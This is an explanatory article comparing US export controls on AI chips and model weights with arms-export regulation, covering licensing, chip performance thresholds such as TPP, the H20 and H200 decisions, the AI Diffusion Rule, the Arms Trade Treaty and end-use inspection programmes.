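# Supply-side controls on AI chips and model weights, compared with arms-market regulation

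## How weapons and AI technology reach their users

Supply-side controls limit access to a technology by regulating those who make, sell, carry or host it. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. The United States now also applies them to the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The basic instrument is the export licence, a government's permission for a particular transfer or class of transfers to a foreign buyer.

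The alternative to supply-side controls is to try to reduce demand. A security guarantee may persuade a government that it needs fewer rifles, a disarmament programme may pay fighters to hand theirs in, and two states may agree to limit the AI systems they build. Supply-side controls make an item harder to get without reducing demand for it, so buyers still have a reason to evade them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through its hardware, counts this incentive among the risks of the approach. Buyers usually evade controls through diversion, the movement of a lawfully made or sold item to a user or use that the authorities did not approve.

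### A consignment of rifles

Suppose an American factory sells 5,000 automatic rifles to the army of a friendly country. The sale falls under the Arms Export Control Act, the main American statute on weapons exports, which the State Department applies through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The core of the ITAR is the US Munitions List, a catalogue of military items. In the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), Category I of the list covers fully automatic firearms up to .50 calibre. The same revision moved semi-automatic rifles from this category to the Commerce Department's control, so different agencies can regulate two rifles that look much alike.

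*Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out the licensing procedure as it stood in July 2026. The factory first registers with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that issues the licences. Before it applies, it must establish who will finally use the rifles, for what purpose and at what destination. The application includes the contract or purchase order and names every freight forwarder. Automatic rifles count as "significant military equipment", so the factory must also attach a signed form that serves as an end-user certificate, which names the final user and includes a promise not to pass the rifles on without permission. If the sale is worth $500,000 or more and the rifles are for a foreign army, the factory adds a statement about political contributions,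 fees and commissions.

Arms sales usually involve intermediaries, meaning anyone between the producer and the end user. A broker may introduce the manufacturer to the purchasing ministry, a freight forwarder books the cargo space, and a shipping line carries the weapons, perhaps through a port in a third country. The invoice for an American export must name the destination country and the end user, and state that nobody may resell or transfer the goods without US approval.

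The obligation continues after delivery. If the ministry later wants to sell the rifles to a neighbouring country, someone must ask the Directorate for written approval, submitting the same papers as for a new licence and a description of the new user. Approval is also required if the rifles go to the ministry's own national police, because the Code of Federal Regulations' definition of *retransfer* covers a change of end user or end use within one country. The definition also covers a temporary loan to a third party.

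Under the ITAR, an exporter needs a licence to send weapons to a foreign warehouse for later resale, apart from one exemption. The Directorate normally grants the licence only if it has already approved an agreement for that warehouse. In the chip trade, by contrast, distributors are ordinary customers.

### An AI server

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. These chips are usually sold in servers, which are cabinet-mounted machines that each hold several chips along with memory, networking and cooling.

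The server's route begins with a designer such as Nvidia, which has no chip factories of its own. A foundry, which manufactures chips to other companies' designs, makes the processor. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Other plants join the processor to its memory. A server maker then builds the machine and sells it to a cloud company, or to a distributor who finds a buyer. The buyer installs it in a data centre, where a tenant may rent its processing time by the hour or the year.

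Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for the financial year to January 2026, lists makers of add-in boards, distributors, server manufacturers, cloud companies, AI developers and system integrators, who assemble complete installations, among its direct customers. Customers with headquarters outside the United States brought in 31 per cent of revenue that year, down from 48 per cent two years earlier. But the location of a customer's headquarters is a poor guide to where the chips go. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe, so the Taiwanese buyer was often only assembling the machine for another company. Nvidia had to estimate this share, whereas the rifle factory must know its end user before it applies for a licence.

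Much of this traffic never touches American soil, which raises the question of how American law reaches it at all. The statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) lists beside the Arms Export Control Act among the legal bases of American controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text of April 2026, these regulations cover everything inside the United States and American-made items anywhere in the world. They also extend to two kinds of foreign-made goods:

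- Goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. The threshold is 25 per cent of the value for most destinations and 10 per cent for a few embargoed ones, and for some items any American content is enough.
- Certain "direct products" of American technology or software, including the output of foreign plants that depend on American equipment. This is how a chip from a Taiwanese foundry comes under American rules.

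The EAR covers most everyday goods, but they can be exported freely. Sellers need a licence only for shipments specified in other parts of the regulations. The EAR does not cover published software and information. It also excludes weapons on the Munitions List, because the State Department alone regulates them.

The company that owns AI chips is often not the company that uses them. Because chips differ widely in speed, the research group Epoch AI compares owners using the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, based on each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The measure is rough, since a chip may be better at some jobs than at others. By this measure, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates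 that the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had perhaps fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e in operation. Such developers rent much of their compute from the large owners.

### A trained model

The third route involves no hardware. Training an AI model produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, license them to a customer, or keep them and sell only access to the model.

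In that last arrangement, hosted access, the developer stores the weights on its own servers or with a cloud company. A customer opens an account and sends a request over the network to the data centre, which runs the model and returns only the answer. Often another firm operates between the developer and the user. A cloud company may sell access to several developers' models under its own contracts, and a software company may build a model into a product it sells to thousands of people. The developer may then know which software company holds the account but nothing about the person typing the question.

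A supplier keeps much more control over a model it hosts than over one whose weights it has published. As host, it handles every request and can close an account at any time. After publishing the weights, it has no further part in what happens to them. In this respect it is in a weaker position than a rifle manufacturer, whose customer has signed a document.

### Properties that matter for control

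Few companies supply advanced AI chips. Epoch AI attributes the large majority of the world's AI compute to five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Sastry and colleagues write that a small number of companies also dominate other steps in chip production, including fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns. By contrast, factories in dozens of countries make rifles, which are an old technology. Model weights also start out with few suppliers, but anyone who obtains a copy can supply them to others.

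One person can carry a rifle, and one rifle is enough to arm somebody. AI chips are smaller, and a handful would fit in a suitcase, but training a leading model takes thousands of them in one place, with a power supply to match. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes large-scale AI work detectable and measurable. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips. A smuggler who delivers one chip therefore adds very little to a training run, although smuggled chips can add up, and Sastry and colleagues concede that some dangerous uses may need only modest computing power.

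Model weights are the only item on these routes that can be copied at almost no cost, whereas each additional rifle or chip has to be manufactured. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

A rifle can last for decades with cleaning, ammunition and occasional spare parts. An AI server needs a lot of electricity, cooling and networking, as well as software from its makers, which gives the supplier some control after the sale. According to BIS, a software key that lets a customer use controlled hardware, or renews the right to use it, needs the same permission under the EAR as the hardware. If the government imposes a licence requirement on a customer after the purchase, the next key also needs a licence.

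Rapid sales growth makes older AI chips matter less, much as wear does. Epoch AI notes that sales have risen so fast that the last two years' shipments would make up most of the world's AI compute even if chips never wore out. A data centre full of three-year-old chips therefore holds a shrinking share of the total, whereas an army can still fight with thirty-year-old rifles.

The buyers also differ. The buyer of a large consignment of military rifles is normally a state, which can sign an undertaking through a ministry and has reason to keep its word if it hopes to buy again. AI servers go mostly to firms. Some are among the largest in the world, while others may be a few months old, with no business history to check. Both kinds of firm use hosted models, as do very large numbers of private individuals.

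### The international agreements

*The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), one of two international agreements that set standards for national rules, is binding and covers conventional weapons, from battle tanks and warships down to small arms. It has no licensing office. Each party must run a national control system and refuse any transfer it knows would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, the party must assess risks such as serious violations of humanitarian law, and refuse if it finds an overriding risk. Parties must also regulate brokers and take measures against diversion. The treaty does not cover AI chips or models.

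The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) had 118 parties in August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), and another 25 states had signed without ratifying. The United States is one of the 25, and it told the United Nations in 2019 that it does not intend to join. Of the 50 largest arms exporters between 2021 and 2025, the ATT Secretariat counts 33 parties, 11 states that have only signed and five that have done neither.

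The Wassenaar Arrangement is a loose group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. Its members agree on two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. Each member writes the lists into its own law and makes its own licensing decisions. Many entries on the Commerce Control List, the American list of dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), come from these lists.

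### What counts as a transfer, and what triggers a licence

The EAR distinguish exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. If a company ships a server from California to Singapore, that is an export, and if the buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a re-export. If the Malaysian owner then sells it to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, or keeps it and puts it to a different use, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer. Each step can require its own licence. Routing the goods through a third country does not help the seller, because licence requirements depend on the final destination.

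US export controls cover electronic transmission out of the country as well as physical shipment. They also cover a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. *The Arms Trade Treaty* uses "transfer" to cover export, import, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, but does not mention a weapon changing hands inside the importing country.

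A licence requirement can depend on the item, the end use or the end user. Item controls apply to products that match technical descriptions on a list; for AI chips, the main test is a measure of processing performance. End-use controls depend on what the buyer means to do, so an ordinary machine tool can require a licence if the seller knows that it is for a missile programme. End-user controls apply to named parties. The best-known list is the Entity List, maintained by BIS. Parties on it may not receive controlled American items without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Even an office computer may need a licence if the customer is on the list, though almost any other customer in the same city could receive it without one.

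BIS requires a licence when a listed party is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee or the ultimate consignee, as well as when it is the end user. In a server sale, the purchaser might be a trading company, the intermediate consignee a forwarder that handles the crates, and the ultimate consignee and end user a data-centre operator that receives the machine and runs it. BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item, whereas a tenant who rents time on the server uses it without receiving it.

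## Licensing: deciding which transfers need permission

Licensing officers ask much the same questions about AI servers as about rifles. They establish what the item is, where it is going and who will handle it. They then apply a review standard, which is a rule on how strongly to favour approval or refusal, and often attach conditions to the licences they grant.

Nearly every export of an item on the US Munitions List needs a licence, whatever the destination, so whether an export is approved depends mostly on the buyer. With chips, by contrast, a small difference in speed can determine whether the seller needs a licence at all.

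### Classifying a chip

The Commerce Control List has an entry for advanced chips, numbered 3A090, and another, 4A090, for computers that contain them. The main test is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The bit length is the size of those numbers in bits. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the formula includes a 2 to match their data sheets. In practice, an exporter multiplies the advertised rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length.

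Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It performs half as many 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is the same at that precision. If a chip's TPP differs between precisions, the highest value counts. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data in which many of the numbers are zero, but the regulations exclude it.

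The first controls, in October 2022, combined processing speed with a second test. A chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on what is now TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's published specifications show how the company responded:

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
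| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. Slower links are a handicap in training, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but each chip calculated as fast as the original.

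*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) closed this gap a year later by dropping the link test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. It also introduced a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Without this test, a manufacturer could sell many small chips, each below the TPP limit, for the customer to combine. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 now came under control if its density reached 1.6, and one with a TPP of 1,600 if its density reached 3.2.

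Nvidia then produced the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the first of these limits, and its area of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, just below the second. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the speed of the H20, depending on the data format, so the H20 was a poor chip for training. But it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100 does. When a trained model answers a question, the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 was good for running models. The government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

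Weapons makers have less opportunity to design around controls, because munitions lists mostly describe what an item does or what its maker designed it to do. To take a rifle out of the entry for fully automatic firearms, a manufacturer has to remove the automatic fire. Nvidia, by contrast, was able to modify the H100 so that it fell outside the 2022 entry while keeping its full processing speed.

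Where arms controls rely on numerical limits, however, manufacturers behave much as Nvidia did. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 states, applies its strictest limits to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Russia has marketed an export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms. Numerical limits, more than anything peculiar to chips, seem to lead manufacturers to design products that fall just below them.

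### Destination and parties

The 2022 rules targeted China. BIS extended them in 2023 to countries in the Middle East and to companies abroad that are headquartered in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*.

The chip rules use a list from arms regulation to decide which transfers need permission. Country Group D:5 in the Export Administration Regulations contains the countries under a US arms embargo. After the State Department took Cambodia off its embargo list in November 2025, BIS removed it from D:5 the following February, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The rules assign a chip buyer the nationality of its ultimate parent company, so a firm in Singapore with a parent in Beijing faces the restrictions on China.

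A firm in Singapore without a Chinese parent needed no licence, which left a wide gap in the controls. The Biden administration tried to close it in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere. Miller & Chevalier describe three tiers of country. The first was exempt, the second could expect approval, and the third, which included China, could expect refusal. The rule also covered some model weights. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

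No replacement came for eighteen months. Reuters reports that data-centre capacity multiplied in countries such as Singapore in the meantime, and that Chinese companies could rent it.

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published an interim rule that formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end user is. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a summary for lawyers, says that BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Chips sent to about 40 other countries already needed a licence. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt in the five countries if they file certain reports. The rule also separately controls chips for foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers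 on a large scale.

The five-country requirement is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, and its logic is closer to that of an arms licence. BIS wants to review each sale to Malaysia because the chips may be sent on to another country, not because it objects to their use in Malaysia.

### The review standard

Articles 6 and 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty set the minimum tests that parties must apply when deciding whether to license a transfer.

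Article 6 absolutely prohibits a state from allowing transfers that would break a UN Security Council embargo or its other treaty obligations, or that it knows, at the time it decides, would be used to commit genocide or other atrocities. These include war crimes such as grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions and attacks on civilians.

Article 7 requires a risk assessment for exports that pass this first test. The exporting state must assess whether the weapons would contribute to or undermine peace and security. It must also consider the risk of violations of humanitarian law, serious violations of human rights law, terrorism, transnational organised crime and serious gender-based violence, and then any measures that might reduce these risks. The state must refuse the export if the risk is "overriding", but the treaty does not define that term. Some parties read it as any substantial risk,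 while others weigh the risk against the expected benefit to peace and security. Under the second reading, a state can approve an export that it knows to be dangerous.

Under the American chip rules, BIS reviews applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial or, between the two, case by case. Most advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates now get a presumption of approval. A presumption of denial stops short of a ban, since an applicant may still argue for an exception, but few companies think it worth the trouble to apply. BIS also presumed denial for civilian firearms going to 36 countries that it considered high-risk, until it withdrew that policy in September 2025.

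### The H200 rule

Until 2026, applications to send top chips to China faced a presumption of denial. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the Nvidia H200 and the comparable AMD MI325X, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if they were already on sale in the United States.

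Under the earlier rules, BIS set a limit and Nvidia designed chips to fall below it. This time, BIS seems to have set the limit to fit existing products. AMD's published speeds give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a per cent below the limit.

An applicant must satisfy a long list of conditions:

- Exports of the chip to China may not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
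- The total sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 per cent of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. BIS's explanation of the rule counts products, while the regulation itself counts their combined TPP. For a single model the two come to the same thing.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chip's specifications.
- The chips may not go to military users, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips over a network. The exporter must pass on to BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and four other countries.

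The chips' speed can be tested in a laboratory before export, but no comparable test exists for the last condition, which depends on what people in China do afterwards. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, cites an analysis by Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, which found that buyers could redirect the chips once they were inside China. Rifle sales present the same difficulty, because an officer who approves a sale to a foreign army also relies on a promise. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a bureau statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

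The government collects its 25 per cent through an import tariff. Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, but the relaxed policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from any other country still face a presumption of denial, so the chips must enter the United States first, where they become liable for the tariff. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the tariff applies to chips in two TPP ranges: 14,000 to 17,500, which includes the H200, and 20,800 to 21,100, which includes the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research and most other domestic uses are exempt, so in practice the tariff falls on those bound for China.

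### What the licensing data show

Licensing decisions on dual-use goods are normally confidential. In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the decisions on AI chips. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send a total of 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868.

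BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what companies wanted. The approvals came close to the ceiling set by the 50 per cent cap, so the low share may not indicate a demanding review. In March Khawam had reported that the cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

The list of buyers drew more criticism than the total. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon's list of companies it identifies as linked to the Chinese military includes all four, which together account for 31 per cent of the approvals. Chris McGuire, a former American official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious national security review. The department replied that the January rule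 had added significant security requirements.

Very few of these chips seem to have reached China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small, and Nvidia has since said it has stopped sending H200s. The Chinese government is part of the reason. Khawam describes it telling technology companies to pause their orders, then granting conditional approvals while reportedly requiring them to buy domestic chips as well.

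An approval shows that the American government was willing to allow a sale, but not that the goods were delivered. In 2021, the same committee released figures for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, both under trade restrictions. Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say* reported 301 licences worth almost $103 billion, granted to the two companies in about six months. BIS objected that approvals alone could not show how well its licensing worked or what had been exported. That objection is fair, but BIS itself holds the missing figures.

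### Congress as a second reviewer

Large arms sales go through a congressional review that chip sales do not. Since 1976 the Arms Export Control Act has required the executive to notify Congress before approving a major sale, 30 days ahead for most countries and 15 for NATO members and some other allies. Firearms orders worth $1 million or more have long counted as major, so the 5,000 rifles in the earlier example would probably qualify. Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

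Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam argues that the useful work happens earlier, in a confidential review that no statute requires. The State Department typically shows a proposed sale to the committees 20 to 40 days before formal notice. Committee staff ask for briefings on the end user, and the chair or the senior opposition member can place a "hold". The department then generally does not proceed until it has dealt with the objection.

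The arrangement depends on the administration's goodwill, because the committee has no legal means of enforcing a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration overrode one and gave formal notice of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

Mast's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would extend the formal part of this system to chips. As introduced in December 2025, the bill would require BIS to send two committees a copy of each application to export advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and three other countries, along with a certification that enforceable safeguards would keep the chips from helping the destination country's military or intelligence services. BIS could issue the licence after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution against it. The bill would also cancel existing licences.

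The thresholds in that version were set with the H20 in mind. Besides a TPP of 4,800 and the 2023 density limits, the bill covers any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, and the H20 has nearly three times that.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a stricter text on 21 January 2026, by 42 votes to 2. Khawam explains that it kept the 30-day notice for chips such as the H200 but required BIS to refuse anything more powerful, with no waiver. To discourage companies from designing chips to fall just below the limit, it also required BIS to refuse any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the lower, H200-class processing thresholds, even if it fell short of the higher ones. This clause leaves companies less room to design around the limit, but they could still sell a chip that falls below the lower thresholds.

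By December 2026 the Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress had not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Accounts of the final text differ. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling China and other countries of concern chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Lau and colleagues, writing three days earlier, describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention the 30-day notice, the part taken from arms sales.

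If the notice survives, the record on weapons suggests that Congress will rarely if ever use it to block a licence. It would be useful for delaying licences and making them public. Mast released the licensing data six months after the last approval in it, whereas under the Act the committees would have seen each application before BIS approved it. Khawam doubts that an informal system of holds would develop for chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that disagrees with it.

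### The dispute over compute thresholds

Supporters of numerical thresholds can argue that they require little judgement. An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from a data sheet before taking an order, and a laboratory can check it. The result does not depend on what the buyer says about its plans. A threshold based on function would be hard to write, because the processor that trains a language model can also run a climate simulation.

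The chips Nvidia designed for China to stay under the thresholds do not show that thresholds failed. Each was worse than the original in some respect, and the H20 was much slower. The harder problem is that TPP measures a single chip, while training a large model takes thousands. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made this argument against the H200 decision in a letter reported in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, writing that "aggregate computing power – not theoretical per-chip efficiency" would drive progress in AI. The volume cap in the January rule partly addresses this, but the cap is set at half of American sales, so it rises as those sales grow.

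A threshold that catches only the best chips one year will catch ordinary ones a few years later, so someone must decide whether to raise it. In July 2025 Moolenaar proposed tying the threshold to the best chip that China can make in quantity, so that American companies could sell products only slightly better than their Chinese rivals'. But people disagree about what China can make. By December Moolenaar was disputing reports of Huawei's progress that had helped to justify the H200 decision, arguing that Huawei had obtained the chip illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. A moving threshold would turn each of these disputes into a dispute about the law. The January version of the AI Overwatch Act instead freezes its thresholds for at least two years, which gives exporters certainty but also gives chip designers a fixed threshold to design around.

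Some critics object to strict limits wherever they are set. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the Munitions List after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. A former congressman who voted for the change argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that it led foreign manufacturers to build and advertise "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. He expects chip controls to have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

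The satellite case is a serious warning, but it applies more to a worldwide licence requirement than to a limit aimed at China. Munitions rules also covered satellite sales to friendly countries, which gave buyers there a reason to look for another supplier. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a similar incentive across much of the world. The rule of November 2026 creates it in five more countries, where the exemption for American-owned companies does not help local firms that want to buy their own chips.

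## End users: certificates, customer checks and inspections

A licensing officer in Washington relies on what the buyer has signed and what the seller knows about the buyer, because the officer cannot see who ends up with a rifle or a server overseas. For a small share of sales, someone also checks in person.

### The end-user certificate

An end-user certificate names the parties to the sale, describes the goods, their quantity and their intended use, and includes a promise not to pass the goods on. The exporter, the foreign consignee and the foreign end user all sign the American form for significant military equipment. If the end user is not a government body, the State Department can ask the government of the end user's country to sign as well.

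The exporting government then has to confirm that the certificate is genuine. Its embassy in the buyer's capital can ask the ministry named on the form whether the signatory works there, has authority to sign and did sign. This should expose a forgery, but it is much less useful against corruption, because an official who sold a genuine certificate to a broker may also be the person who answers the embassy. In other cases, a government issues the certificate in good faith and its army takes the weapons into stock, but years later the government gives them to an ally or a militia, which the exporter could not have foreseen from the certificate.

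Between 1936 and 1938, the Greek arms company Pyrkal used Greek and Mexican end-user certificates to supply German weapons through Greece to both sides in the Spanish Civil War. The certificates helped German arms reach the Republicans, even though Germany was fighting for Franco and its airmen were bombing the Republican side.

Even if an end-user certificate cannot prevent retransfer, the exporting government can enforce it by refusing spare parts and ammunition to a buyer that breaks its promise.

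Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty requires every member state involved in a transfer to take measures against diversion. The exporting state must assess the risk beforehand and consider ways to reduce it. The treaty suggests examining the companies involved, asking for further documents or assurances, and refusing the export. Importing, transit and exporting states must cooperate and exchange information, as far as their laws allow. A member state that detects a diversion must act on it, for example by alerting other affected states. The article does not require anyone to inspect weapons after delivery, though it mentions programmes that the exporting and importing states might agree on. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, runs two inspection programmes for weapons.

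### Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry

The State Department's programme, Blue Lantern, covers commercial sales such as the 5,000 rifles. Officials may check a foreign buyer before the department grants a licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. They confirm that the buyer exists and ordered the goods. After delivery, they also ask to see the goods.

The department chooses most of its cases using a watch list of about 295,000 entities. According to a summary of the programme's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, officials reviewed 173,514 name matches in the financial year 2025 and began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. They closed more than 350 cases, of which 27 per cent were unfavourable. The firm reported that more than a third were unfavourable the year before.

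These percentages are a poor guide to arms exports in general, because officials pick cases that already look doubtful. The fall is also hard to interpret, because officials began about a third more checks in 2025 than in 2024, and the extra ones may have involved less suspicious buyers.

The most common reason for an unfavourable finding was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases. In 29 cases officials had damaging information about a party or judged it unreliable, in 20 they could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Only five involved insecure storage. These figures add up to more than the unfavourable total, so some cases evidently had more than one cause. Most of these reasons are grounds for distrusting a buyer rather than proof that weapons have been diverted. That is enough for a check before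 shipment, because the department can still refuse the licence or remove the party from it.

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the American government itself sells or gives to other governments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Military staff at American embassies must make at least one routine check every quarter, usually during a visit they are making anyway. One officer noticed markings on American vehicles suggesting that the receiving country's army had moved them to a unit the American government had not approved.

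More sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, get "enhanced" monitoring. Once a year, the staff assess the security of the storage site and check the inventory by serial number. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. At another post, an inventory showed that some night-vision devices were missing.

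This is about as thorough as end-use monitoring gets, but the follow-up is poor. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations, 53 still open. The State Department, which is responsible for investigating, had known about 23 of the open cases for more than three years. In one case an adversary had reportedly obtained an anti-tank missile. The tracker listed the missile's serial number, yet the official in charge told GAO that he had not investigated. Another official could not remember a report that an American military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation.

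Some incidents go unreported. Embassy staff told GAO that if a storage door had the wrong lock, they might ask the army to fix it before reporting anything. A defence official said staff might also keep quiet about unsecured night-vision devices for fear of upsetting relations with the country. Golden Sentry was also not designed to detect misuse, so an inspector can count the trucks that the United States supplied for border security without learning that the police have used them against demonstrators.

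The Intercept (2025) reports that early audits during the war in Ukraine found shortfalls in the tracking of sensitive weapons, and that later audits found marked improvement after the United States expanded enhanced monitoring and added staff. The Ukrainian government had strong reasons to cooperate because it needed further deliveries. But American staff had difficulty reaching the sites, and in 2022 the Defense Department began to let armies in hostile environments count the weapons themselves and report the results. Better compliance therefore meant that more weapons had up-to-date records, some of which relied on the recipient's own count.

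European governments began inspections later. In 2015, Germany decided to make some foreign buyers of small arms agree to inspections after delivery as a condition in the end-user certificate. It carried out the first one in India in 2017. Getting the buyer's consent before the sale removes a common excuse for refusing an inspector afterwards.

### How BIS checks end users

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the same method for dual-use goods. Its visits, called end-use checks, can take place before it grants a licence or after shipment. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the financial year 2025, several times as many as under Blue Lantern. Only 54 took place before shipment.

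Until the rule of November 2026, AI chips were often shipped to Southeast Asia without a licence application that would have prompted an early check. The rule gives BIS a chance to check these buyers before the seller ships the chips.

Export control officers, law-enforcement staff whom BIS stations at embassies, carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), an audit of firearms exports, found that BIS had 11 such posts in October 2024. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove gave the same number at a congressional hearing in February 2026, reported in Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. If every post was filled all year, each officer made nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, while also working with foreign governments and explaining American rules to local companies. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS,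 told the same hearing that resources were "spread thin" (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). BIS has since asked for 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings.

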